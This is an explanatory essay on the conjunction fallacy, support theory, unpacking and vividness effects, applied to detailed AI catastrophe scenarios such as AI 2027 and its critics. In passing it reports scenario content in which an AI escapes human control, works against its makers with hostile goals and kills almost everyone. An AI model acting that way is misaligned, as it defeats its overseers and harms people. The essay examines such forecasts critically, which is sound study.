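Representativeness has trouble explaining conjunction errors when there is no single stereotype for the conjunction to match. Costello and Watts cite experiments in which people made the error about imaginary aliens, for whom they had no stereotype. People also made it when the conjunction described two separate people, such as "Bob is a bank teller and Linda is a feminist."

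Averaging could explain conjunction errors even when the two statements are unconnected. Someone who gives "bank teller" 10% and "feminist" 80%, then averages them, would give the combination 45%, which is higher than "bank teller" alone. But simple averaging predicts an error whenever the two parts differ in probability, and many combinations rarely produce one. It also can't explain why the runner Peter's two achievements together seemed more likely than either alone. A later version gives more weight to the less probable part and adds random variation, which sometimes pushes the answer for the combination below the answers for both parts. If this version is right, people whose judgments vary more should make fewer errors.

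Costello and Watts predict the opposite. In their model, people reason correctly but have unreliable memories. Someone estimates how common an event is by checking remembered episodes and counting those that contain it. With a small probability *d*, the person misreads an episode, counting the event when it was absent or missing it when it was present. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is:

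average estimate = P + d − 2dP

Suppose that *d* is 10%, that an event's true proportion is 5%, and that the event together with some detail has a proportion of 4%. The average estimates are then 14% and 13.2%, which are both too high but in the right order. Individual answers scatter around these averages, so a person will sometimes give a higher answer for the combination than for the event alone. This happens most often when the event is unlikely and nearly always comes with the detail, because the two averages are then close together.

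The model also predicts that if we add people's estimates for A and for B, then subtract their estimates for "A and B" and for "A or B", the distortions cancel and the result averages zero, as probability theory requires. Costello and Watts found results very close to zero, which representativeness gives no reason to expect. Averaging can also produce this result if people swap the weights they give A and B when they judge "or" instead of "and", because the two averages then add up to the sum of the estimates for A and for B.

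In its simple form, the noise model allows an error rate of at most 50%, because at worst the estimates for the combination and for the outcome alone vary around the same average. Costello and Watts argue that higher rates, like those in the Linda problem, come from flaws in the experiments. The model also implies that the average estimate for a combination will not exceed the average for the outcome alone, which is a more serious limitation for forecasting. It cannot explain why separate groups gave higher average estimates to the invasion of Poland with a diplomatic break, or to the Californian earthquake with a flood, unless memory is noisier for the combination than for the outcome alone.

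Published data do little to help choose between these accounts for rare events. Veloz and Sobetska (2024), in *Analyzing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact*, examined 4,080 articles that cited the 1983 paper up to 2016. Only 37 properly reported estimates for a conjunction and both its parts, and almost none of those data concerned events with a probability below 10%. The account that best describes judgments about Linda may therefore not be the best one for judgments about human extinction.

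### When a detail teaches the reader something

A forecaster who had overlooked an invasion of Poland could reasonably think a break in US–Soviet relations more likely after reading about one. The probability of a break has two parts:

P(break) = P(invasion and break) + P(break without an invasion)

Suppose the forecaster first considers only a break without an invasion and answers 1%. After reading about Poland, the forecaster gives a break with an invasion 2%. The probability of a break must now be 3%, three times the original estimate, and the reasoning is sound as long as 2% is a fair judgment. But the 2% counts towards both the detailed story and the break, so the story can never be more probable than the break. A forecaster who gave the story 2% and the break only 1% would have to give a break without an invasion a probability of minus 1%.

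A reader of an AI scenario can learn in the same way. Someone who has worried only about people using AI as a weapon may read a story in which an AI escapes human control, and reasonably raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. How far to raise it depends on the combined probability of all the routes of that kind they had overlooked. The dates and place names in the story don't justify raising it further.

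Hertwig and Gigerenzer found something similar in a version of the word-counting problem. One group estimated that 425 of the 2,000 words in four pages of a novel were seven-letter words ending in "ing". Another estimated that 212 were seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, although these include all the "ing" words. A third group answered both questions, and its average was lower for the "ing" words (282) and higher for the broader class (457). The "ing" question probably reminded them of words they would otherwise have missed when estimating the broader class. Even so, 26% of this group gave the "ing" words the higher number.

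In the Polish example, one group could estimate a 1% chance of a break in diplomatic relations and another a 2% chance of an invasion and a break, even if every member of both groups held consistent beliefs. A comparison between groups can therefore prove only that the description changed the estimate, and that one person could not consistently give both average estimates.

Hertwig also warns more generally about comparing judgments from separate groups, citing a paper by Michael Birnbaum on how to show that 9 is greater than 221. Each number brings different comparisons to mind, so a group that judges only 9 may call it large while a group that judges only 221 does not. This is less of a problem for the forecasts, because 1% means the same thing to both groups, whereas each group judges "large" by its own standard.

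An experimenter has to ask the same person about both events to find a contradiction. That person can then apply anything learned from the longer description to the shorter one. People ranked the two outcomes of Borg's final side by side, so such learning cannot excuse their errors.

### Findings that survive every reading

How often people make the error depends heavily on how the question is asked, so the 85% who chose the feminist bank teller are a poor guide to how many people misunderstand probability. Both sides accept that most people obey the conjunction rule when they see both descriptions and estimate how many people fit each. Yet some people still break it when they bet, or when the options rule out reading "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist".

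The effect found when separate groups judge each description does not depend on a misreading of "probable" or "and". The question about words in a novel uses neither term, yet the group asked about the narrow class estimated about twice as many words as the group asked about the broad class that contains it.

If many people read "probable" as "plausible", the Linda results show that a fitting detail makes a description more plausible, and judging it so is not a fallacy. But anyone who then treats a scenario's plausibility as its probability, for instance when deciding how much to spend on preventing it, will give too much weight to well-told stories.

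## When does detail make an event seem likelier, and when less likely?

In most of the experiments described so far, people gave higher estimates to more detailed descriptions. Other experiments found the opposite, sometimes when both descriptions covered exactly the same event. The direction of the effect depends largely on what the detail adds, which may be another step, a named example, a probability or a picture.

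### Chains of steps and events with many routes

People tend to overrate events that need several likely steps in a row and to underrate events that can happen in any of several unlikely ways. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, found both errors by asking people to choose between bets. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, reported the odds:

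| Bet | How to win | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Draw a red marble from a bag that is half red | 50% |
| Chain | Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Many chances | Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Players put each marble back before drawing again. Most people preferred a bet that required every draw in a series to succeed over a bet on a single draw, and preferred the single draw over a bet that required only one success in several draws. In both comparisons, they chose the less likely event.

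Tversky and Kahneman explained both errors by anchoring. Someone judging the chance of drawing a red marble every time starts from 90%, the chance of a single red marble, and does not come down far enough. Someone judging the chance of drawing at least one red marble in several tries starts from 10% and does not go up far enough. They expected people to make the same errors outside the laboratory. People would be too optimistic about plans with many steps and would worry too little about accidents in a nuclear reactor, which fails if any essential component fails.

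The bets differ by only two percentage points, so people's choices are weak evidence of the size of the error. Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, asked participants to estimate the chance of drawing a jar's only red marble at least once. The jar held 20, 100 or 300 marbles, and the number of draws, with replacement, equaled the number of marbles. The chance is about 64% in each case, but the average estimates ranged from 38% to 42%. When other participants chose between 20 draws from the 20-marble jar and a single draw with a known chance of winning, 217 of 300 preferred the single draw.

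The error disappeared when Yousif and Keil replaced the jar with a button. Participants imagined pressing the button 100 times, with a 1 in 100 chance of a prize each time. The arithmetic is the same as for a jar of 100 marbles, but the average estimate was 25 points higher and close to the correct 63%. In a choice between bets, 71 of 100 people preferred the 100 presses to a single press with a 65% chance, so they overrated the event with many chances.

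Anchoring cannot explain the difference, because both versions start from the same small chance. Yousif and Keil suggest that people imagine a stock of prizes that must come out sooner or later, unless something, such as putting the marble back, reminds them that each try is independent of the last. They allow for other explanations, such as that people feel more in control when drawing marbles. People do not always underrate events that can happen in many ways.

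It is hard to train people out of overestimating the probability of a chain of events. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave people more experience with the separate events in a combination. Their estimates then followed the true probabilities more closely but were still too high. Memory aids that displayed the probabilities of the separate events reduced the error, so people seem to err partly because they struggle to keep several numbers in mind at once.

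All these games have known odds, and in the marble and button bets each try is independent of the others. The steps in a forecast usually depend on each other, and nobody knows their probabilities. The bets give a reason to expect people to overestimate the probability of a long chain of plausible steps, but we can't use them to work out by how much.

### Naming the forms an event can take

People may also underestimate the probability of an event that could happen in many ways, because they do not think of them all. To unpack a broad event is to name some of the forms it could take without changing what the description covers. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death from an accident", so the two have the same probability.

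Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, predicted that people would nevertheless give the longer description a higher probability. According to their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and the same event can have several descriptions. Each description has some amount of support, which is the strength of the evidence that a person can call to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to an alternative A, is its share of the total support:

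judged P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

The theory also assumes that unpacking a hypothesis into separate forms never reduces its support:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ)

Suppose "accident" has a support of 2 and "any other cause of death" has a support of 8. The judged probability of an accident is then 2/10, or 20%. If the question names some kinds of accident and this raises the support for "accident" to 3, the judged probability becomes 3/11, or 27%. If it names some diseases instead and this raises the support for other causes to 12, the judged probability of an accident falls to 2/14, or 14%. Naming a specific cause can add support by reminding people of a possibility they had overlooked or by drawing attention to one they already had in mind.

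In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory on 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. The physicians read about a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. On average, the first group gave "none of the above" 50%, while the second group gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which cover the same possibilities, a total of 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

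In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man of 67 who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the estimates should add up to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues attributed the excess to attention, since the physicians could hardly have forgotten that a patient might live for more or less time than the question specified. Each group gave too much weight to the outcome named in its question and too little to the unnamed alternatives.

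When medical students judged the same patient, one group gave him a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay and another gave him a 21% chance of dying during it. If people simply overrated whatever they were asked about, these figures would add up to more than 100%, but they add up to 99%. Support theory predicts this because, when there are only two possibilities, asking about one makes the other obvious.

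Unpacking also changed what medical students would do for a patient. They all read about the same woman with lupus, an immune disease, who had a fever and a headache. When the text mentioned only sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious conditions.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes a rival explanation for totals above 100%. In its model, people judge a probability from a small sample of imagined cases and adjust the answer towards 50%. Small probabilities therefore come out too high, and the total exceeds 100% by more as the number of separate estimates grows. The errors cancel for two complementary events, as they did for the medical students. But a constant adjustment cannot explain the heart attack figures. For four estimates to total 164%, the adjustment would have to be strong enough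 to give even an impossible event an average of 32%, but the physicians gave death in hospital only 14%.

Unpacking an event does not necessarily improve the estimate. Redelmeier and colleagues report that every group in the heart attack experiment gave an estimate above the frequency in the medical literature.

The physicians also gave each possibility its own number. A reader usually forms a single impression of a whole list, and there is weaker evidence that listing the possibilities strengthens that impression. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, point out that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted this effect in three problems and found it in two. In one, people gave "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" a higher probability than "homicide". In the other, they gave "a not guilty verdict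 or a hung jury" a higher probability than the absence of a guilty verdict. The longer description may have reminded people of a hung jury, which is easy to forget.

### When naming forms lowers the estimate

In an earlier study that Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe, students rated death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" as less likely than death from "a natural cause". Support theory rules this out, because unpacking an event into examples should never reduce its support. Asthma and flu are not the natural causes of death people usually think of first, and they seem less likely to kill someone than heart disease or cancer.

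Hadjichristidis and colleagues tested whether the choice of example mattered by giving 162 students in Britain and the United States a series of short descriptions. One was of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely Sarah was to hate some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. Others saw the same question with an example added, either tarantulas, which a child might well hate, or horses, which Sarah would probably like.

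| Wording of the question | Example | Mean estimate, all descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| No example | "hates some types of pets" | 56.2 |
| Typical example | "hates tarantulas or some other types of pets" | 57.3 |
| Untypical example | "hates horses or some other types of pets" | 44.6 |

The typical example barely changed the mean, while the atypical one lowered it by nearly 12 points, even though the question about horses still includes tarantulas and every other pet Sarah might hate.

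Two further groups spent a minute memorizing a list of words that included the typical or the untypical example, then answered the question without an example in it. Their mean estimates were 55.1 and 55.0, which suggests that the untypical example lowered estimates only when it was part of the event students were judging. But the study had only seven usable descriptions, and the results varied enough between them that other examples might produce a larger or smaller drop.

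Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that naming typical examples had no effect on estimates, while naming untypical ones lowered them. They propose that people interpret a broad category in terms of its typical members. People who read "a disease" already think of the usual fatal diseases, so naming those adds nothing. When they read "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease", these examples replace the ones they would have thought of and make death from disease seem less likely.

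On this account, an untypical example can also raise the estimate if it makes a stronger case than the examples it replaces. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, reports that Sloman and colleagues found evidence for this too. This resembles the finding that a motive raises the estimate most when it is plausible but not obvious.

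Adding an unconvincing example with "or" can even make a description seem less likely, though it can't make the description less likely to be true. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski cite an experiment in which people judged Linda more likely to be a journalist than to be "a journalist or a realtor" (an estate agent), although every journalist fits the second description. People seem to have averaged how well Linda fitted the two jobs, when either job would have made the description true. They did not make this mistake about a randomly selected American, perhaps because they thought about how many people have each job.

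The mix of examples also matters. In four experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai found that, overall, descriptions with varied examples received higher estimates than descriptions with similar ones. One question asked how likely an Italian businessman was to travel in the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". Another version named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. These scattered cities may bring more of the continent to mind than three cities in eastern Europe do.

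People who saw only eastern European cities may have thought the question was about eastern Europe, in which case a lower estimate would be correct. To prevent this misreading, the experimenters stated the alternative in the question, such as "not travelling to any European city". This makes the intended category clear to a careful reader, but some participants may not have read carefully.

Detail can also lower an estimate by making an event harder to take in. In *Unpacking Unpacking* (2011), Redden and Frederick report six studies in which unpacking often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could easily think of the details themselves. They found that the added detail made the event less simple, which people took as a sign that it was less likely. For example, someone who knows dice learns no more from "a two, a four or a six" than from "an even number", but the list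 takes more effort to read.

Redden and Frederick expect obvious examples to lower an estimate, while Sloman and colleagues found that typical ones leave it unchanged. In the insurance study, however, people offered to pay more for hospital cover when it named disease and accident, the most obvious causes of a hospital stay. Several influences probably explain these differences, since a list can remind people of possibilities, replace the examples they would have thought of, and tire them. The net effect depends on the list and on how much the reader already knows.

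Even the finding that two complementary estimates add up to 100% has exceptions. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found that the total can fall below 100%. For example, they asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others how likely the reverse was. The two average answers added up to less than 100%. Few people know either freezing point, so each question brings little supporting evidence to mind, and people think too little about the alternative.

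### Stating the probability of each route

A list of routes has a different effect when it gives the probability of each. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes a new infection. According to UC San Diego's *The More Specifics People Have on Potential Dangers*, people who also read the names of several types of flea thought a bite was more likely. Those who also saw a probability for each type thought it was less likely, though the total was still 58%.

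Karmarkar and Kupor called this the unlikelihood effect and found it in 13 experiments, with both good and bad outcomes. They suggest that small numbers prompt thoughts about how unlikely the event is, and that these thoughts carry over to the total. According to their paper's abstract, as reproduced by Neuroscience News, learning about an additional low-probability route made the outcome seem less likely even when that route increased its actual probability.

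People's answers varied widely around this average. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original data and found that most people who saw the separate probabilities still answered close to the stated total. In most of the experiments, a small group gave very low answers and pulled the average down. Some of them may have averaged the probabilities instead of adding them, which would give about 8% for seven types of flea with a combined probability of 58%.

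Ingendahl and colleagues then repeated the flea experiment and asked people to explain their answers. Among those who mentioned the 58%, the effect was absent. Among those who did not, it was large. But people could have made up their explanations after answering, so the next experiments tried to prevent the mistake:

| Version of the flea experiment | Size of the effect, in standard deviations |
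|---|---|
| Original materials | 0.70 |
| With a pie chart of the probabilities | 0.23 |
| After a practice problem that required adding percentages | 0.00 |

(A standard deviation measures how widely the answers are spread.) If low numbers automatically made an event seem unlikely, a calculation about car ownership should not have removed the effect.

The effect was harder to reduce in other cases. In one experiment, people read that a lack of vitamin B12 could harm the immune system by affecting any of 21 proteins, each with a probability between 2% and 8%. The probabilities added to 96%, but the text did not give the total. The effect was 1.39 standard deviations, and a pie chart reduced it only to 0.87. Only eight people in the groups that saw the list later gave the correct total. In another experiment, the text gave a total of 86% and divided it between two types of pollen. A practice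 problem reduced the effect by more than half but did not eliminate it.

The vitamin experiment more closely resembles a forecast that lists several routes to an outcome and leaves the reader to combine them. Few readers will add the probabilities, and some will form an impression closer to the probability of a typical route than to the total. Ingendahl and colleagues recommend that people who communicate risks present the separate probabilities in an easily understood form or leave them out. Stating the total and explaining that the routes add up to it would also address the most common mistakes, though this may not be enough for every reader.

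These experiments measured people's impressions with an unnumbered slider that ran from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely". Some people may have known that the total was 58% and still set the slider lower, because a list of single-digit figures changed what they counted as "likely".

### Vividness and imagination

A detail is vivid if it makes an event easy to picture, whether or not it fits the event or helps to explain it. A bright purple getaway car makes a bank robbery easier to picture, but it is no more typical of robbers than a grey one and does not explain the robbery. Most of the experiments on representativeness and causes did not try to separate vividness from fit, so we need other evidence to tell whether vividness affects how likely an event seems.

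Some evidence comes from how people judge things they have to construct in their heads. In an experiment described in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper, people estimated how many different committees they could form from ten people. The median estimate was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The correct answer is 45 for both, because every choice of two members leaves a group of eight. Small committees seem more numerous because they are easier to imagine.

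Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge practical risks in the same way. Someone who pictures many difficulties that an expedition is not equipped to handle may come to think it extremely dangerous, even if those difficulties are unlikely. But the person may badly underestimate the risk if some of the real dangers are hard to imagine or do not come to mind.

Explaining how an event might happen makes it seem more likely, possibly because an explanation supplies causes. To test whether imagining the event was enough, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had some students imagine Jimmy Carter winning the coming US presidential election. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, list Carroll's study among several in which people who had imagined or explained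 an outcome judged it more likely.

In another of those studies, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance.

Sherman and colleagues concluded that the effect of imagining an event reverses when the event is hard to imagine, so trying to imagine catching a disease can make it seem less likely. This would happen if people judge probability by how easily they can picture something. Difficulty picturing an event is different from the effort of reading a long list, because even a short description can be hard to picture.

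Asking people to imagine an event is a stronger intervention than giving them a vivid text, which they may skim or dislike. Smith and Shaffer note in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* that research on vivid messages has produced conflicting results. They argue that vivid elements help a message when they match its theme and can interfere with it when they don't. In the robbery example, a purple car might distract readers from a warning about bank security. This research is only indirectly relevant to forecasts, because a message can persuade people to act without changing the probability they assign to an event.

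People can imagine an outcome without becoming less accurate. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* cites a 2021 study in which combining facts with imagined consequences improved people's perception of pandemic risks. The facts matter because imagination alone doesn't show people which dangers are common and which are rare.

| Type of detail | Effect on the judged likelihood | Strength of the evidence |
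|---|---|---|
| A cause or trait that fits | Usually raises it | Strong, though the size depends heavily on the question |
| Another likely step in a chain | Lowers it too little | Fairly strong, but mostly from games of chance |
| Forms that people had overlooked | Usually raises it | Strong when people judge each form separately, weaker for one overall estimate |
| Typical forms that people already had in mind | Little change, or a move in either direction | Mixed |
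| Untypical and unconvincing forms | Lowers it | Moderate, from several studies by overlapping groups of researchers |
| A low probability for each route | Lowers the average | Strong, but a minority of respondents produces much of the effect |
| Imagining an event that is easy to picture | Raises it | Moderate, with less evidence for vivid writing |
| Imagining an event that is hard to picture | Can lower it | Limited |

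## Do detailed stories of AI catastrophe mislead their readers?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used these experiments to criticise detailed stories of the future in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes. He argued that the conjunction fallacy also affects long-range forecasts.

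His evidence included the forecasts about Poland and another result from the 1993 insurance study. Business students due to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. Separate groups offered an average of $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for cover on both flights and $7.44 for cover on the whole trip.

Yudkowsky warned that vivid details can distort spending as well as belief. People might pay more for diplomacy to stop China from waging war with nanotechnology than for a defence against nanotechnology attacks from any source, although the defence would protect them in more cases. He cited the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism while neglecting emergency services that could respond to any disaster. Even readers who know a story is unlikely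 can make this mistake, because the story can lead them to prepare for one danger instead of many.

### Treating every detail as a burden

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in two online essays in September 2007. He ended *Conjunction Fallacy* by asking readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. In *Burdensome Details*, he proposed as a remedy that readers feel each detail as a burden and ask how anybody could know it.

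One of his examples is a story in which China refuses to abide by an international agreement and a nanotechnology arms race follows. Evidence that an arms race is likely doesn't show that China will be the one to refuse, so the reader should ask separately, "how do you know it will be China?" When a writer supports one claim in a story well, readers can easily accept the rest too.

To combine the details, Yudkowsky suggested adding up their "absurdity", which he measured in bits. A claim with a probability of one half has one bit of absurdity, a claim with a probability of one quarter has two, and each further halving adds another:

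absurdity of (A and B) = absurdity of A + absurdity of (B given A)

Yudkowsky used bits of absurdity to explain an experiment about President Reagan, in which 68% of people thought Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers. If the support has four bits of absurdity (a 1 in 16 chance) and the cut has one (1 in 2), whether or not Reagan gives the support, then together they have five bits, or a 1 in 32 chance. Yudkowsky thought people average the absurdity of the two claims instead of adding it, so the believable cut makes the pair seem less absurd than the support alone.

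Adding bits is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the answer is only as accurate as the probability given to each detail. Yudkowsky also thought the forecasters who read about Poland should have cut their estimates by a factor of at least four. That figure comes from a single experiment, and no fixed discount suits every detail, because details range from nearly certain to very unlikely.

A reader who commented on *Conjunction Fallacy* pointed out that someone who sees only the detailed forecast does not know how likely they would have judged the shorter one. Yudkowsky's other piece of advice in *Burdensome Details* helps more with this. He suggested that the forecasters could have listed possible reasons for a break in diplomatic relations, which would have improved their estimate and reminded them that an invasion of Poland was only one possible cause.

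### Loosemore's objection

Yudkowsky had posted an earlier version of his argument to the mailing list SL4, during a discussion of forecasts like those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Loosemore (2006) replied in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* that the experiments did not show what Yudkowsky thought they did.

Richard Loosemore suggested that the students who judged the chance of a flood anywhere in North America never thought of earthquakes. Those who read about a Californian earthquake may have taken the link to a flood for granted and estimated only the chance of a deadly earthquake. He offered this as a possibility and did not test it. It would explain the error, but the second group's answer would still be wrong, because many deadly earthquakes cause no flood.

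His objection about forecasters is stronger. He agreed that anyone whose prediction depends on several things all happening should get the probability right. But he thought many forecasters were doing something else, such as describing a cluster of trends or giving several partly independent arguments for the same conclusion.

Suppose a writer describes three developments, each with an independent 10% chance of happening. The chance of catastrophe is about 27% if any one of them would be enough to cause it, but only 0.1% if all three have to happen. A critic who counts the details without checking whether the catastrophe requires all of them could therefore mistake a strong case for a weak one.

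Loosemore also argued that forecasters may rely on intuitive judgments too complex to express as probabilities. This defence is weaker, because the conjunction rule limits what the answer can be, however the forecaster reached it.

One commenter on *Burdensome Details* defended detailed stories as illustrations. A novel like *Frankenstein* has almost no chance of coming true as written, but it can make a general warning about reckless experiments much easier to understand. The commenter also saw a risk that some readers will mistake the fictional details for the claim.

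### What *AI 2027* claims

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is far more detailed than the stories Yudkowsky was criticising. It opens in mid-2025 and covers 2027 month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of increasingly capable AIs, from Agent-0 to Agent-5, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to catch up. In late 2027 there are signs that Agent-4 is working against its makers, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

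The story then has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, and its AIs turn out to share human goals. Five supplements explain the forecasts of computing power, security, AI goals, the arrival of AIs that can replace human programmers, and the speed of progress after that.

On the opening page, the authors call the story their "best guess" but only one of many possible futures, and say their goal is "predictive accuracy". They chose to be concrete because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague, and because specific predictions let people check later who was right. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again.

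In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked Eli Lifland, one of the story's authors, which parts readers should take as likely. Lifland said the authors had tried to make the story as plausible as possible for its level of detail. On the main points, such as the timing, the AIs' hostile goals and the government's involvement, they tried to describe what they thought most likely. They also had to fill in many details that they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they had to choose the AIs' specific goals, and Lifland recalled giving their choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

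The claim is therefore that the main points of *AI 2027* will happen, though the other details may differ. Human extinction, the most frightening detail, is one of the less certain ones. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, and remembered many of the authors being close to 50% when they wrote the story. By these estimates, a reader who accepts everything up to the AI takeover should still roughly halve the probability when adding extinction.

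The AI 2027 scenario also has fewer surprises than real history usually does. Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, agreed with much of the forecast but called the scenario "unrealistically smooth". Harms argued that adding a war, a terrorist attack or a sudden change in the law would make the scenario more realistic, but that any particular shock would also make it less likely to come true.

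The authors knew this, and in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* they gave the example of a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A story made of the most likely events would include none of them, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 66%. Lifland later thought the authors should perhaps have included more wild events, though critics would then have criticized them for it.

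Tversky and Kahneman's die with four green faces and two red shows the same conflict. Green is the most likely result of every roll, so the most likely sequence of 20 rolls is 20 greens, though hardly anyone would call that sequence typical of the die. Similarly, a writer who chooses the most likely event at each step produces an atypical story. Adding a few shocks to make the story feel real makes it even less likely.

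### Marcus's charge

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, argued that narrative technique, not forecasting, was "carrying the weight" in *AI 2027*. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he called *AI 2027* an effective work of fiction that its authors had dressed up as science with graphs and citations. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him identify the techniques.

Some passages read like a thriller, such as one where a troubled President wonders whether the AIs are really on his side. Marcus also noticed that the story tends to turn to politics when a reader might want to know how an AI works. For instance, readers learn that the President has seen Agent-3 in a briefing and that his advisers agree human-level AI is imminent. As the story goes on, the language becomes more emotional and the AIs seem more like people.

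Marcus compared the effect to the Linda problem, since people love vivid scenarios but judge their probability poorly. He also multiplied invented probabilities for eight of the story's steps and got a number close to zero, but this method can itself produce badly wrong estimates.

Lifland's account of how the authors worked partly supports Marcus. They forecast computing power early and used that forecast directly in the story, but their timing forecasts came later and mostly explained reasoning they already had. The story's timeline originally followed the median estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author. His median had moved later by publication, but the authors kept the dates, including the 2027 in the title, because changing them would have meant rewriting a large part of the story, though all of them still thought 2027 was among the most likely years.

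Marcus was less fair about the technical content. He wrote that the story gives no real mechanism for its advances, and he dismissed "neuralese recurrence", one of the breakthroughs behind Agent-3, as science fiction. An expandable box in *AI 2027* explains that the term means feeding a model's internal numerical states back into its earlier layers, so that it can reason at length without writing its thoughts in words. The box also cites a 2024 paper from Meta that tried the idea, explains why the leading companies had apparently not adopted it, and describes how the story might differ if they never do. Harms found the account of how OpenBrain trains Agent-2 "excellent". People who read only the main story get mostly plot, because the arguments they could assess are mostly in the boxes and supplements.

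Marcus called the supplement on programming thoughtful, but thought it showed only that AIs could surpass human programmers in 2027, not that they would. Lifland accepted several criticisms that other people made of the timing forecasts, but rejected the view that such exercises have little value.

AI Futures Project openly says on its *About Us* page that the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* to be engaging, and that "the fun parts of the text are his". Lifland thought the rewriting had probably contributed a great deal to the story's success. Marcus is therefore probably right that narrative technique won *AI 2027* much of its audience. However, he gave no evidence about readers to support his further claim that the technique led them to misjudge the scenario's probability.

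### The details in one passage

A passage titled "Mid 2026: China Wakes Up" shows how a story can combine details that have different effects. In the story, American export controls have left China with about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. China's leader has always distrusted software companies, but hawks in the Communist Party persuade him to commit to the AI race. He begins to nationalise AI research and builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power station. Chinese spies plan to steal the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of OpenBrain's best model.

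| Detail | Main role | Likely effect on the judged probability |
|---|---|---|
| The state takes over AI research, urged on by party hawks | Fits a common picture of China's government | Raises it for readers who share that picture, and may lower it for others |
| A shortage of chips and weaker models give China a reason to steal OpenBrain's weights | Supplies a cause | Raises it, perhaps more than any other detail |
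| The data centre is at Tianwan and has secure living quarters | Decoration | Uncertain, and probably small |

Some details have more than one role. Tianwan, the largest nuclear power station in the world, helps explain where the electricity comes from, but any other large source of power would work just as well in the plot.

Whether a detail fits depends on the reader. Harms thought that the Chinese generally like to follow close behind the leader, and so doubted that they would nationalise the industry in 2026 or use up valuable spies to steal a model. These details made the story less believable to Harms, but another reader might find them typical of China's behaviour.

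The motive for the theft seems to meet all three of Tversky and Kahneman's conditions. It explains the act, is fairly likely in itself, and would not occur to many readers if they were asked only how likely China was to steal an American AI model. The theft in turn explains later events. Chinese spies narrow America's lead by stealing Agent-2 in February 2027, which gives the committee a reason to keep racing at the end of the year.

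Each of these steps seems natural once the previous one has happened, so a reader may give the first too little attention. The theft makes most sense if China is well behind, and several critics doubted it would be. Harms was not convinced that China was falling further behind. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the authors had underestimated China's chance of matching or overtaking the United States.

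Decorative details are the hardest kind to judge. The name Tianwan may make the scene easier to picture, but there is little evidence that vivid writing alone raises probability estimates. Such a detail may instead persuade readers that the authors have done their research and deserve trust on other points, an effect that the experiments on Linda and on the forecasts did not measure.

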